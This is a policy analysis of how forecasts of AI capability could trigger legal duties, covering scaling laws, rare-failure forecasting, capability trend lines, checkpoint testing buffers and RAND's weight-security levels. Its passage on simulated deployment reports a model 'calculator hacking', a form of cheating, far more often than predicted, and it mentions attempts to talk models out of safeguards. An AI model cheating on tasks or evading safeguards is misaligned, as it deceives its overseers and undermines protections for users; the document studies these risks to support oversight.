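Small runs can mislead developers even about whether post-training helps. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and improved only those with roughly 100 billion. A developer that measured the effect on its proxy runs would have lowered its forecast when it should have raised it. Another team soon got the same benefit in smaller models with a different architecture, so the size at which a technique starts to work can change.

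Similarly, asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Tests on smaller models would have suggested that the technique was useless.

Users can also give a finished model more computation for each task. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts will produce at least one success 92% of the time. A forecast based on a single attempt would be too low by a factor of about 18. Repeated attempts help most where success is easy to recognise, as it often is for someone trying to break into a computer system. Tools have a similar effect, since a model that makes mistakes in long calculations can avoid many of them by running code.

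Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the law's categories fit this kind of progress badly. The EU's AI Act attaches its duties to "models", while "systems" and "agents" may be replacing models as significant sources of risk. Its compute threshold counts the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo thinks that wording would need a very broad reading to cover the source of a reasoning model's abilities. A trigger based on forecasts would have the same gap if the developer forecast only what the model could do on its own. The law would have to specify the tools, number of attempts and computing budget that the forecast should assume.

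A forecast that leaves out new post-training methods and tools will usually be too low, because developers adopt them to make models more capable, and the duties will then start too late.

### Dangers without a good test

A developer needs a test before it can forecast a score. The most direct test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons would be to have untrained people try to make one with its help. No responsible tester would do this, so testers have to use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work or supervised trials with harmless materials.

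The better substitutes are hard to use for forecasting. Patel and colleagues note that tests of the most advanced abilities often require human experts or outside experiments, so they can be expensive or inaccessible. To fit a curve, a developer has to repeat the test on every proxy run, and might pay for a dozen expert-graded trials that all end in failure.

Written questions cost less and give more varied scores, but they measure the danger less directly. A forecast that a model will answer 80% of a set of virology questions does not show whether it can help someone whose cell cultures keep dying. The legal trigger then depends on a judgement about how scores relate to harm, and fitting the curve more carefully does not improve that judgement.

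### Rare behaviour

Some dangers depend on what a model does only rarely. A model might nearly always refuse to explain how to make a poison but comply with a few unusual requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model likely to comply with one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably miss the failure, while ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred that cause it.

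Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures. For each query, they measured the probability of a harmful answer instead of recording only whether one appeared. They found that the highest probability among n queries, p, tends to grow in a regular way as n increases, with −ln p shrinking by roughly the same proportion each time n grows tenfold.

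Suppose p is 0.1% for the worst of 100 queries and 1% for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, p is about 5% for the worst of 10,000 and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

The team tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of the experiments measured a stand-in for real help, such as the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence of instructions.

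The method assumes that future queries will be the same kind as those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. This can happen when the small sample lacks a rare but dangerous kind of prompt, so the fitted line describes only the safer ones. People who want to misuse a model will search for such prompts.

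OpenAI has tried to make the test queries more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Their estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But they predicted that one kind of cheating, "calculator hacking", would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the simulation also loses resolution as behaviours become rarer.

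These methods are useful for deciding whether to release a model, but they come too late for a duty that must start before training. Jones and colleagues extrapolate an existing model's behavior from a few queries to many, and the method of Williams and colleagues requires a release candidate. Neither method predicts how a larger model that has not yet been trained will behave.

### Averages and particular abilities

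Developers can forecast loss well, and they can forecast an average over many tests more easily than a single test. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Gadre and colleagues had found clearer trends when they combined dozens of tests, even though individual tasks were hard to predict. A later finding was that only 39% of Gadre and colleagues' 46 tasks scaled smoothly, but an average can still be easier to predict because errors on separate tasks partly cancel. If forecasts for 46 tasks each had a typical error of 10 points, and the errors were independent, the typical error for the average would be only about 1.5 points. Errors with a common cause, such as an unexpectedly good post-training method, would not cancel in this way.

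A capability threshold usually concerns one dangerous ability, and an accurate forecast of a model's average score can hide a large error on that ability. If a model scored 15 points higher than forecast on a test of finding software flaws, and exactly as forecast on 45 other tests, its average would be only a third of a point above the forecast.

A law could still use forecasts of loss and average scores to start precautions early, because they are reasonable evidence that a planned model will be more capable overall than earlier ones. They are a poor basis for exempting the model from those precautions, because they are much weaker evidence that it will lack a particular dangerous ability.

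## Forecasting from the trend across released models

A regulator can see how released models score on public tests, even if it never sees a company's proxy runs. It can fit a curve to those scores against release date or training compute, then extend the curve to a later date or a larger training run. Companies don't have to cooperate, and they can't bias the result by leaving out inconvenient runs. However, the forecast describes the whole industry rather than the individual model to which a legal duty usually applies.

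### Scores at a given amount of compute

Companies get different amounts of capability from the same compute because their data and methods differ. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto therefore started from models' scores on standard tests and looked for a few weighted sums of those scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first sum is a rough measure of general ability and accounts for about 80% of the variation, according to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). An S-shaped curve then converts general ability into a score on a particular test. Ruan and colleagues called this an observational scaling law because it uses models that other people have already trained. They also recorded predictions and checked them against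 models released later.

The method has limited use before training because the forecaster must first test some models from the new family. It can also predict from compute within a single family, but Pimpale and colleagues warn that such forecasts would be too low because they leave out technical advances between families.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a model trained with a given amount of compute can score after good post-training, which matters for choosing a compute threshold. They used about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and 2,400 that they tested themselves. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to have 98% of models at or below it at every level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves were at 54% for a set of hard mathematics problems and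 42% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

To see whether the curves held for newer models, the team divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted each curve to one period and checked it against the next. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 points of the intended 98%. A gap of 2 points can still mean that 4% of models are above the curve rather than 2%, and the share doesn't measure how far above it they are. The team compared only models within the range of compute that the older ones covered, so the results don't show whether the curve holds for a training run larger than any before it, which is often the kind a regulator worries about.

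The attainable score changed most on the mathematics test. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that it rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on a broad test of knowledge. Some of these gains may come from training small models on more text, which uses more compute. Even so, a law that exempted models of this size because they were bad at mathematics would have been out of date within four years.

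### Scores at a given date

Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, but release dates are public. Release dates may also predict scores better than compute does, because later models benefit from improved methods as well as more compute. Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on 38 models and six tests, fitting each method to older models and predicting the best scores among newer ones. A curve fitted directly to release dates had a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting general ability from the release date, and then the score from general ability, reduced the error to 8.2 points. The same two-step method had an error of 10.5 points when it started from compute. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year or more ahead would be.

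The team also forecast the abilities of agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps. For these forecasts, they measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Their best guess in early 2025 was that agents would reach 90% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Their best guess for when agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, was also December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, a window of almost eight years that an agency could hardly plan around.

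The forecast dates depended heavily on elicitation. With simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified test, while the best public setup using the same model fixed 62%. The forecast date for a score of 90% was January 2028 with simple tools and March 2026 with better ones. If a law set that score as a threshold without specifying the setup, the forecast dates for reaching it would differ by nearly two years.

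### The length of task a model can finish

Tests with a maximum score stop being informative once models approach it. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure without a fixed ceiling in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and fitted a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

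Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the growth has sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast that looked too low within two months. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 in case progress had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, measured about 12 hours, which a trend with a doubling time of 210 days would not have reached until August. But the 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the trend's value for February of about 6 hours, so the model may have been far ahead of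 the trend or almost on it.

The interval was so wide because few tasks in the set were long enough to challenge the model. METR has warned since May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Growth remained exponential for some abilities, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

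Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human completion times could still shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to more than five months of growth at the 2025 rate. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses different tasks, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's figure. The required success rate makes an even larger difference. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the same model at 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%. A threshold expressed in hours would therefore have to specify both the tasks and the success rate.

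Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Models can therefore pass quickly through that range, and a trend that includes it may overstate how easily they will move from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Turning an error in score into months

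The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, reported that the best score had risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It fitted the line to 13 models, each of which had the highest score when it came out.

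With a straight line, an error in score converts directly into an error in time:

error in years = error in points / points gained per year

An error of 5 points equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year, or ten months at 6 points a year, the rate for earlier models.

Suppose a regulator decides that leading developers need a certain safeguard once the index reaches 180. Epoch's line reaches 180 in about September 2027. If the line is 5 points too low, the index will get there earlier, in May 2027, and if it is 5 points too high, the index will get there later, in January 2028.

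Epoch's published scores allow a simple test of the method. A line through the scores of the six record-setting models from September 2024 to August 2025 also rises 14 points a year. The table compares this line with the next seven records, up to June 2026, and with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9.

| Model | Release | Line | Score | Difference in time |
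|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 152.6 | 150.3 | 2.0 months behind |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 154.2 | 153.1 | 1.0 month behind |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 | none |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 157.3 | 156.2 | 0.9 months behind |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 158.4 | 158.6 | 0.2 months ahead |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 160.2 | 161.7 | 1.3 months ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.0 | 162.5 | 0.4 months ahead |
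| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | 167.9 | 174 | 5.2 months ahead |

For ten months the line was never off by more than 2.3 points. The test is slightly generous because it uses scores as Epoch calculated them in September 2026, and some may differ from those available a year earlier. Fable 5.2 then raised the record to 174, which is the best model's score on Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. The line would not have reached that score until April 2027.

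One model so far ahead doesn't prove that the trend has changed. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for early November went up to about 174, which put Fable 5.2 right at its upper limit. About one record in twenty should exceed that limit by chance. But there is other evidence of faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

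The possible change in rate considerably affects the forecast date in the example. Starting from Fable 5.2's score, the index would reach 180 in April 2027 at 14 points a year, or in January 2027 at 28 a year, compared with September on the original line.

### New techniques, unreleased models and specific dangers

A trend continues only while developers keep finding improvements at the usual rate, and one company's new technique can change that rate across the industry. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Extending Epoch's trend line for models before then would have predicted a score of 162.5 in about May 2029. Claude Fable 5 reached it in June 2026, almost three years sooner. A prediction interval gives little protection against this kind of error because it assumes that the line stays straight.

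Narrow abilities can jump further above the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* examines the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. An earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, put the 50% time horizon for these tasks at 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

Release dates also come too late for duties that apply during training. If a company releases a model three months after finishing it, the trend across released models lags the company's real position by 3.5 points on the index. Safeguards on public versions can also hide what the underlying model can do. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology added to Fable. Someone testing Fable, the widely available version,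 could easily underestimate the underlying model's abilities in those two areas.

Finally, a general index, such as an average over many tests, can hide a large error on one ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including the two with the highest index scores. A regulator can instead forecast from a narrower test such as Cybench, but it then has fewer results and gets intervals several years wide.

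### What the law could base on a trend

A trend is suitable for decisions about the industry's timetable. A legislature could require every leading developer to have a given level of weight security by a set date, and bring the date forward if the index rose faster than expected. The date should come from the early side of the forecast. In the example, the upper edge of Epoch's interval would reach 180 around March 2027, six months before the central line. The legislature would also have to allow for the time between training and release. An agency could use the same forecast to decide when to hire testers or review a compute threshold, and to question a developer whose own forecast for its next model is far below the trend.

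A rule can use the pace of progress itself as a trigger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes such a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. A law with such a trigger would need to specify the index used to measure progress, the comparison period, and who decides whether the threshold has been met.

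A trend can't classify one planned model, because models released at the same time differ too much. In Epoch's data, models released in July 2026 have scores ranging from 145 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 162 for Claude Opus 5, a gap equal to about 14 months of frontier progress. Exempting a model because of the trend would be especially risky, since the model that departs furthest from it may be the one using a new technique.

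## Testing checkpoints during training

A developer that relies on a forecast made before training has to predict the whole run. If it also tests checkpoints, each forecast only has to extend to the next test, which is much easier. Testing at every fourfold increase in compute keeps each forecast well within the order of magnitude or so over which fitted scaling laws tend to hold. Each test also replaces the last forecast with a measured score, so errors do not build up over the run.

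Testing gives warning before a crossing only if the developer acts at a score below the dangerous one. The gap between the two scores is the safety buffer.

### When to test

One option is to test whenever compute has grown by a set factor. Companies that do this usually count effective compute, which accounts for better methods as well as more operations. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), tripling both compute and efficiency increases effective compute ninefold. Without this adjustment, a developer whose methods were improving quickly would test too rarely.

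A calendar schedule, such as a test every week, is easier for outsiders to check but doesn't adjust to how fast the model is changing. If a training run lasts 64 days on a constant number of chips, tests at every fourfold increase in compute would fall on days 1, 4, 16 and 64, with none in the three-quarters of the run between days 16 and 64. Weekly tests would cover that period closely, although compute grows only 12% in the last week. They would cover the first week poorly, since compute grows eightfold between day 1 and day 8, but the model can do little at that stage.

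Developers can also test at the end of each training phase or before giving more people access, when they have to make a decision anyway. But a phase can last for months, and a model can cross a threshold partway through.

The last option is for the developer to run a quick automated test on nearly every checkpoint, and a full evaluation when the score reaches a preset level. This ties the timing of full evaluations to the model's actual progress, provided that the test score rises before the dangerous ability appears.

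### Schedules in current frameworks

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Each developer chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its safety framework. It can define them by time, training compute, development stage, user access, the compute used to run the model, or the model's affordances, such as the tools it can use. A worrying result should lead to a broader or full assessment. The chapter also requires a full assessment before the model goes on the market, whatever the earlier results.

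An earlier draft gave more specific examples. As quoted in Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*, it suggested milestones at "every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute" and at set levels of training loss or test performance. The final measures on trigger points contain no such numbers.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates when a company might test a model during development. Its hypothetical developer tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each post-training phase, and when benchmarks show new capabilities. It also tests before giving the model to new teams, connecting it to new tools, or relying on it for important internal work. METR does not present this schedule as its own recommendation.

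The largest developers have moved away from fixed intervals. In 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* set a target of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The assessment process in Google's *Version 3.1*, published on April 17, 2026, has no such interval. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it examines checkpoints at the end of a post-training run to see whether their capabilities have changed materially. It repeats the full assessment if the change could undermine its earlier reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

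Anthropic's policy from October 2024 required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes three stages: preliminary tests, a comprehensive evaluation, and a decision by senior staff. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, has neither the compute trigger nor the six-month trigger. Anthropic now promises a public Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has publicly analysed. These publishing deadlines don't set how often the company tests a checkpoint.

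OpenAI is similarly flexible. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" and commits the company to a set of evaluations before deployment. It sets no compute or calendar interval for assessments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, arranges safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse on release. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its approach to the most serious risks, but in August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

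Flexible schedules let developers test when they expect a change, but are harder to enforce. A regulator can more easily check whether a company tested after a fourfold increase in compute than whether it tested at an "appropriate" time.

### How large the safety buffer must be

A safety buffer has to cover three things. The model improves between one test and the next, and it may improve again while the developer waits for results. The test may also have understated its ability because of weak elicitation. The score at which the developer must act is therefore:

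action line = danger line − gain between tests − gain while awaiting results − elicitation shortfall

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 60 and gains 8 points with each doubling of compute. The developer tests at every fourfold increase in compute, which is two doublings, so the model gains 16 points between tests. It gains 3 more during grading, and weak elicitation can lower the measured score by up to 10 points. The action line is therefore 60 − 16 − 3 − 10 = 31.

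The action line must be this low because a checkpoint can score 10 points below its true level. A checkpoint might score 30, just under the line, when its true level is 40, so the developer continues training. The true level is 56 by the next test and 59 by the time the results arrive, so the developer finds out just before the model reaches 60. If the action line were 41, a checkpoint could score 40 with a true level of 50, and the model would pass 60 before the next test.

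More frequent tests allow a higher action line:

| Test at every | Gain between tests | Action line |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold increase | 8 | 39 |
| 4-fold increase | 16 | 31 |
| 6-fold increase | 21 | 26 |
| 10-fold increase | 27 | 20 |

This buffer only ensures that the warning comes before the model crosses the threshold. If the developer keeps training while it installs a safeguard, it must also subtract the gain over that period.

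The gain per doubling is a forecast, so a cautious developer would use a high estimate. At 12 points per doubling, the model gains 24 points between tests and 4.5 during grading, and the action line drops to 21.5. A buffer based on a steady rate does not cover a sudden jump. In its August 2026 assessment of misalignment risk, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

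Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined its buffer as a sixfold increase in effective compute. In the example, this would be worth about 21 points, enough to cover the 19 points of gain but not the elicitation shortfall. The policy addressed the shortfall with a separate rule. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to predict the right buffer precisely. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that the evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, so the company had relied on rough predictions.

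Google still uses the idea but does not publish a number. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. Samwald and colleagues also ask for a safety margin that allows for later improvements and weak elicitation. It must also cover the chance that safeguards fail or that someone gets around them.

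A low action line produces false alarms, and on some tests it would be too close to chance to be useful. Guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a line of 31% is barely above chance. The developer would need an easier test on which weaker models already show differences. False alarms are less disruptive if the developer first responds by assessing the model more closely. Google responds to an alert by first assessing how near the model is to the critical level, and it may raise the alert threshold if the model is still far away. The buffer also has to include time for this assessment.

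### Why a half-trained model can score too low

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may fail at a task within its abilities because it follows instructions poorly. It may also be a little less capable than it would be after a short final phase of training. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which often improves a model quickly, and many save their best data for this period.

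Testers can correct for much of this by training a copy of the checkpoint further while lowering the learning rate, giving it some brief post-training, and then testing it with suitable tools. Anthropic's first policy specified 1% of compute for elicitation. The 2024 version replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort expected of adversaries, because fixed methods can become outdated.

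Developers can miss simple steps when eliciting a model's capabilities. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had not asked the model to write out its reasoning, or had not taken the best of several attempts. It considered the risk that it had greatly underestimated the model's capabilities to be low. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

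The 10-point allowance in the example may be far too small. As described earlier, better tools raised one model's score on a software test from 33% to 62%. An allowance of 29 points, to match that gain, would put the action line at 12.

A developer can use its previous model to estimate how much checkpoint tests understate capability. It can take an old checkpoint, give it the post-training that the finished model received, and compare the new score with the one recorded at the time. If the score rises from 22 to 40, the original score was 18 points too low. The right allowance for this gap also depends on who might use the model. Google notes that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do. It does not expect this for AI research, where Google can also judge a model by how much it speeds up the company's own work.

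### Reinforcement learning between tests

Testing schedules based on total compute work badly once reinforcement learning starts, as the S-shaped curve described earlier shows. Suppose pretraining used 100 units of compute, and reinforcement learning raises the pass rate from 20% towards a ceiling of 60%, reaching the halfway point after 5 units. With the steepness used earlier, the model scores 28% after 2.5 units of reinforcement learning and 52% after 10, a gain of 24 points for a 7% increase in total compute. A schedule with a test at each fourfold increase in total compute would not require one in that interval, and a rule of 8 points per doubling would predict a gain of less than one point.

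Effective compute should in principle count improvements from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning made a model as good as one pretrained with five times the compute, effective compute would have grown fivefold and a test would be due. But the developer has to test the model to find out how much it has improved, so it can't use effective compute to decide in advance when to test.

The older Anthropic and Google schedules had a separate limit for post-training for this reason, but at the 2025 rate, the length of software tasks that leading models can complete would grow about two and a half times in six months. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and gives this as a reason for automated evaluations that the company can repeat frequently. Another solution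 is to count reinforcement learning compute separately and test each time it doubles. In the example, that would leave at most about 13 points between tests.

### What testing costs

Elicitation needs relatively little compute. Suppose each test takes 1% of the compute used so far. If a developer tests at every fourfold increase in compute, each test takes four times as much as the one before, and the whole series takes about 1.3% of the finished run's compute. Testing at every doubling raises this to only 2%. By comparison, Constantin reports an overhead of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring, a separate safeguard.

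Pausing the run to wait for results can cost more. If 50,000 chips sit idle at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the developer loses $2.4 million a day, or $12 million over five days. It can avoid part of this loss by giving the chips other work, or all of it by continuing to train and accepting a larger buffer. How much larger the buffer must be depends on when the test takes place. In the 64-day run, with 8 points per doubling, five days of grading add about 3 points if they start on day 16, but more than 9 if they start on day 4.

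Thorough evaluations can take longer. OpenAI reported preliminary evidence about Astra two weeks before its firmer finding. The draft of the EU Code quoted by Inference Magazine suggested that allowing at least 20 business days for evaluations before release could indicate enough time. If a test of that length started on day 16 and training continued, the model would gain almost 12 points before the results arrived, and the action line would fall from 31 to about 22.

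Inference Magazine argues that repeated testing will become impractical as models improve. Multiple-choice tests cost little to run, but measuring how much a model helps a novice with a practical project might require new volunteers at every milestone. Testing a model on long automated tasks might require running 100 copies of it, and if 6 succeeded, it still would not be obvious whether the developer should stop training.

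This is a strong objection to running the full set of tests at every trigger point, though the final Code does not require that. Developers can use cheap tests to decide when an expensive one is worth running, but the objection still holds for dangers that no cheap test tracks. Anthropic's experience supports part of the objection. The company finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and used the extra time to improve elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. In the example, a developer that tests twice as often but elicits 10 points less ends up 2 points worse off, because the shorter interval recovers only 8 points.

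### A checkpoint can be stolen before its test

A developer can test a checkpoint only after saving it, and a saved checkpoint can be stolen. If the tests show that it is dangerous, a thief could already have taken it while testing was under way. Deleting the checkpoint or moving it to a more secure system does not affect a stolen copy. Sending it to outside testers can increase the number of places it could be stolen from.

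The buffer, which is the usual reply to this problem, works only if security is already adequate for every checkpoint the developer holds. In the example, the newest checkpoint has a true level of 59 when the results arrive. That is below the danger line of 60, but a thief could easily add the missing point through post-training. If a thief could add 15 points, the danger line for security purposes is 45, and the action line falls to 16. Even the lower action line doesn't help if the developer's security was designed for models that score 10, because checkpoints well below that line are then already poorly protected.

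Company and EU rules partly address this. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, set conditions for storing a model as well as for deploying it. Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, but this still left a period of weaker protection. Under the EU Code, developers protect a model throughout its life, until they publish or securely delete its weights, unless it is less capable than a model anyone can already download. They may strengthen security in stages as capabilities grow.

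Developers can safely add security in stages only if each stage is in place before the model's capabilities require it. When training starts, a developer needs enough security for the most capable checkpoint it could have by the time the first test results arrive, allowing for any capabilities a thief could add. If a checkpoint then scores below the action line, the same security should be enough until the next results arrive.

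## How long safeguards take and how fast capability grows

A developer can have adequate security in place when training starts only if it began building that security early enough. How early depends on how long the security takes to build and how quickly models are approaching the capability threshold. Some safeguards take days or weeks, but the slowest may take five years.

### What a developer has to build

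The largest item is a secure training cluster, which includes the building, the network and the chips. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy research institute IAPS, finds that building security in from the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. The lead time can therefore begin with the design of the data centre, perhaps before anyone has planned the model that will be trained there.

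Access controls limit which people and programs can reach the weights. They are mostly software and office rules, so a company can introduce many of them within months. Misuse filters, which block dangerous requests and answers, can also be quick to install because a developer can adapt the ones it built for its last model. Making them reliable is harder, and nobody can say when that will be done. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls the robust detection of adversarial content, including attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, an open research problem.

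Monitoring requires detection software, computing power and staff who can respond at any hour, and hiring security staff is slow even for a rich company. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, said the team had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people.

### RAND's five security levels

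The most detailed estimates of build times are for weight security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

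| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic access control |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that protect weights in use |
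| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the target is for the attacker. The leading states can mount the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop more than a hundred times a year, but they reserve their full effort, which SL5 is meant to stop, for a handful of targets.

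Nevo and colleagues thought companies that made it a priority could carry out most of their urgent recommendations within about a year. These include moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and starting a programme against insider threats. Measures against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". These measures include isolated networks for training and research, and new hardware that lets a model answer questions without exposing its weights. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

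These figures are expert judgements, not records of finished projects, and the experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before investing in the next, but it advises those that need to climb several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures of the higher levels straight away.

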